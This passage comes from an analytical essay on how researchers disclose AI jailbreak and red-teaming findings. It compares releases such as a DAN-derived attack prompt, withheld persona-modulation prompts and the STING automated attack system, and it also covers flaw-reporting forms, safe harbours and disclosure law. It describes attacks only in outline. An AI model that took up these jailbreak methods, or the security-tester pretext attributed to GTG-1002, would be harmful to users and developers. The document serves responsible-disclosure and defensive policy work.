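| Access on request | Nothing, unless someone lies or leaks | Full details, if it asks | Full details, if the authors approve them |
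| Coordinated disclosure | Nothing until the agreed date | A head start | The findings, after a delay |
| Private reporting | Nothing, unless someone leaks | Full details, with no public pressure to act | Nothing |

Access on request seems like a good compromise, though someone has to judge the requests. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warn that researchers without clear rules may share sensitive findings only with close contacts. This would exclude strangers with equally good reasons to ask. The team also found that researchers disagreed widely about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release prompts at all.

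### What five studies released

The CAMEL paper includes the messages from its "Bad Mind" run, so readers can see that they contain little an attacker could use. A summary saying that two agents had planned to take over the world would have sounded far more alarming than the transcript.

Tian and colleagues printed a complete attack prompt in the appendix of *Evil Geniuses*. They don't discuss the risk of publishing it, or mention warning OpenAI or the makers of the three frameworks. They justify the research by arguing that developers should look for such weaknesses before deploying groups of agents. The prompt was adapted from DAN, which had been circulating for months, so it probably taught attackers little. But a short description would have told most readers nearly as much.

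Shah and colleagues were much more careful with persona modulation. They described the steps of the attack but withheld the prompts and details of how they made them, and they removed the key parts of a printed answer about making drugs. They also told the organisations behind the three models before publishing, though they do not say in their note how long before. In their view, people have to find a problem before they can fix it, and it is better to learn of one from research than from a failure in use. Other researchers needed to know what kind of weakness existed, but did not need enough detail to copy the attack easily.

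It is hard to tell how much withholding the prompts achieved. Lu and colleagues later used role prompts from a dataset they credit to Shah and colleagues, who had offered to work with other safety researchers. Shah's team may have shared the prompts on request, as intended, but if someone rebuilt them from the published description, an attacker could have done the same.

Talokar and colleagues had more to withhold, because STING is a program that plans and runs whole attacks. They linked to its code and published the instructions for its agents. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that people could use such a system against real agents. They recommend that any released code come with clear notes on its intended use, but such notes will not stop someone who means harm. They do not say in the statement whether they told the developers of the five models they tested. Google had a second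 reason to be told, because its Gemini 3 Pro wrote the attack plans.

Developers can use the study's comparison of defenses without having the attack prompts. On Qwen3-Next, the study's safety instruction worked far better than Prompt Guard, a filter made by Meta, which lowered the model's harm score in English by only about 4 percent.

The public release of *AgentHarm* is easier to defend. A list of harmful tasks doesn't show anyone how to get a model to do them, and someone who wants a forged passport already knows what to ask for. Andriushchenko and colleagues concede that people could use the benchmark to build more harmful agents, as they could with any measure of harm. But its tools are imitations, so an agent that learns to use them well does not become equally good at real crime. The team kept 30 percent of the tasks private to keep later scores reliable, not because the tasks were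 dangerous. Developers might accidentally train models on the tasks if they were public. Talokar and colleagues have already saved work by taking all of STING's scenarios from the public part.

Among these five papers, the most careful release was in 2023, and the only one to include a whole automated attack was in 2026. Five papers are too few to show a trend, but nothing in them suggests that researchers have settled on a common practice.

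Researchers can also leave out the wrong things, as critics said Anthropic did when it published no indicators of compromise (the traces an attack leaves behind) for GTG-1002. Publishing these traces shows the attackers what the company noticed, so they can switch to new addresses. But unlike prompts, which mostly help people who want to repeat an attack, traces mostly help people who want to know whether it has reached them.

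### Why the rules of software security fit badly

Security researchers have a fairly settled routine for software flaws. They report the flaw to the company that makes the program, keep it confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and then publish. The deadline gives the company time to write a patch and a reason not to delay. The routine works best when a single company is responsible, agrees that the problem is a flaw, and can finish a patch.

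A jailbreak often affects several companies. Shah and colleagues' prompts worked unchanged on models from three developers, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also warns that failures may carry over from one system to another. This makes it hard to choose a publication date. Suppose that five developers each have a 90 percent chance of finishing a fix within 90 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five finish is

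0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

so about four times in ten, publishing on day 90 would expose at least one company's users. Waiting for the slowest company gives the secret more time to leak, and more companies know it than in the usual software case. Notice may also be of little use to some of them, such as the developers of Vicuna, an open-weight model.

Some weaknesses have no patch. In 2023, Shah and colleagues noted that the DAN jailbreak had already gone through 11 versions, as developers blocked old prompts and users wrote new ones. If a developer can block only particular prompts, attackers gain almost as much from a paper published 90 days after the developer is told as from one published right away. Advance notice still lets the developer block those prompts and start watching for variants, but there is no clear date after which publication is safe.

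People may also disagree about whether a model's behaviour is a flaw at all. Anyone would call a program broken if it let strangers read a customer's email, but whether a model should write a crude insult depends on what its developer allows. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as something that allows people to violate an explicit or implicit policy, so the same answer can be a flaw in one company's model and acceptable in another's. Andriushchenko and colleagues based their tasks on major providers' terms of use, and say they did not mean to settle which tasks a model should refuse. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was partly a disagreement of this kind, since Anthropic's safeguard blocked work that Katie Moussouris considered ordinary defence.

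### Reporting to several companies at once

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Some had found a flaw in several companies' models and asked the team where to send it. The team often named several places, each with its own form.

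The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked for the name of the model but had no standard place for other details that developers need to reproduce a problem, such as the version and whether the person had used it on a website or inside another company's product. Only two asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports consider this critical for deciding which to handle first. Those two forms were Google's and the one from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws.

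Three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some way to coordinate with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same weakness. A company has little commercial reason to help a rival. If a researcher tells only one developer, the others may not learn of the weakness until someone exploits it.

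Their remedy, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form with six required fields and further questions that depend on the answers. It produces a report in a standard format, which the reporter can download or send to the developers, agencies and databases they choose. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends a similar system, a centre that lets organisations subscribe to labels. For example, Meta could receive every report about Llama 3.3, and a government agency could receive every report with consequences for cybersecurity.

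Either system would spare researchers a lot of paperwork. But sending details of an unfixed flaw to dozens of recipients makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports, although the recipients do. Security researchers have tried early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

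### Protection for outside testers

The terms of service of many AI companies forbid researchers from looking for the weaknesses they would report. Longpre and colleagues (2024) say that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Researchers also feared lawsuits, for instance under a US law against unauthorised access to computers.

The paper proposes that companies offer two safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company agrees not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical one, it also agrees not to penalise their accounts, and to restore any that it suspends by mistake. Some companies already offered legal protection in 2024, but mainly for traditional security research, such as finding ways to break into accounts. OpenAI extended its protection to research on model safety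 after reading an early draft of the proposal. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change.

The promise about accounts is harder to keep safely. GTG-1002's operators claimed to be security testers, so a company that spared everyone who made that claim would have spared them too. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The company would then rely on a check outside the conversation, as OpenAI does when it vets defenders. The legal promise carries less risk because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules, but a company can't promise that the state won't bring criminal charges.

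Fear of losing an account seems to influence which models researchers study. Many have chosen Meta's Llama models, partly because they can run them on their own computers without an account. But coordinated disclosure does the least good for open-weight models like these. The companies' terms may therefore push researchers away from the models whose developers could best use a warning.

This evidence comes mostly from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They note that it excludes people who avoided such research altogether, so it can't show how common the problem is. The company policies they describe also date from early 2024. In 2026, *FLARE-AI* still called safe harbours essential and treated researchers' legal liability as an open question.

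### Rewards, conferences and legal duties

Some companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses, which gives people a reason to disclose them privately instead of posting them online. These programmes often cover less than researchers might expect. Google's programme accepts three of the company's four categories of prompt attack. It sends reports of forbidden content, which would probably include many role-play jailbreaks, to other channels. Anthropic's large rewards have been for universal jailbreaks in fields such as chemical and biological weapons. Criminals may be the only people willing to pay for a better way to make a model write fraudulent letters.

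Conferences can make researchers explain their decisions. The papers on STING and FLARE-AI both appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and both include an impact statement, a section on the work's possible effects on society. The STING paper warns of misuse in its statement but prints the attack instructions in its appendix. To prevent this, reviewers would have to examine what researchers plan to release as well as the reasons they give.

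The law is beginning to require some reports. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which deals with incidents involving high-risk AI systems. They define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation in the real world, and a vulnerability as something that may lead to an incident. A jailbreak tested only in a laboratory would usually be a vulnerability, so a duty to report incidents would probably not cover it. FLARE-AI accepts reports of both incidents and vulnerabilities, but it does not prepare them for regulators.
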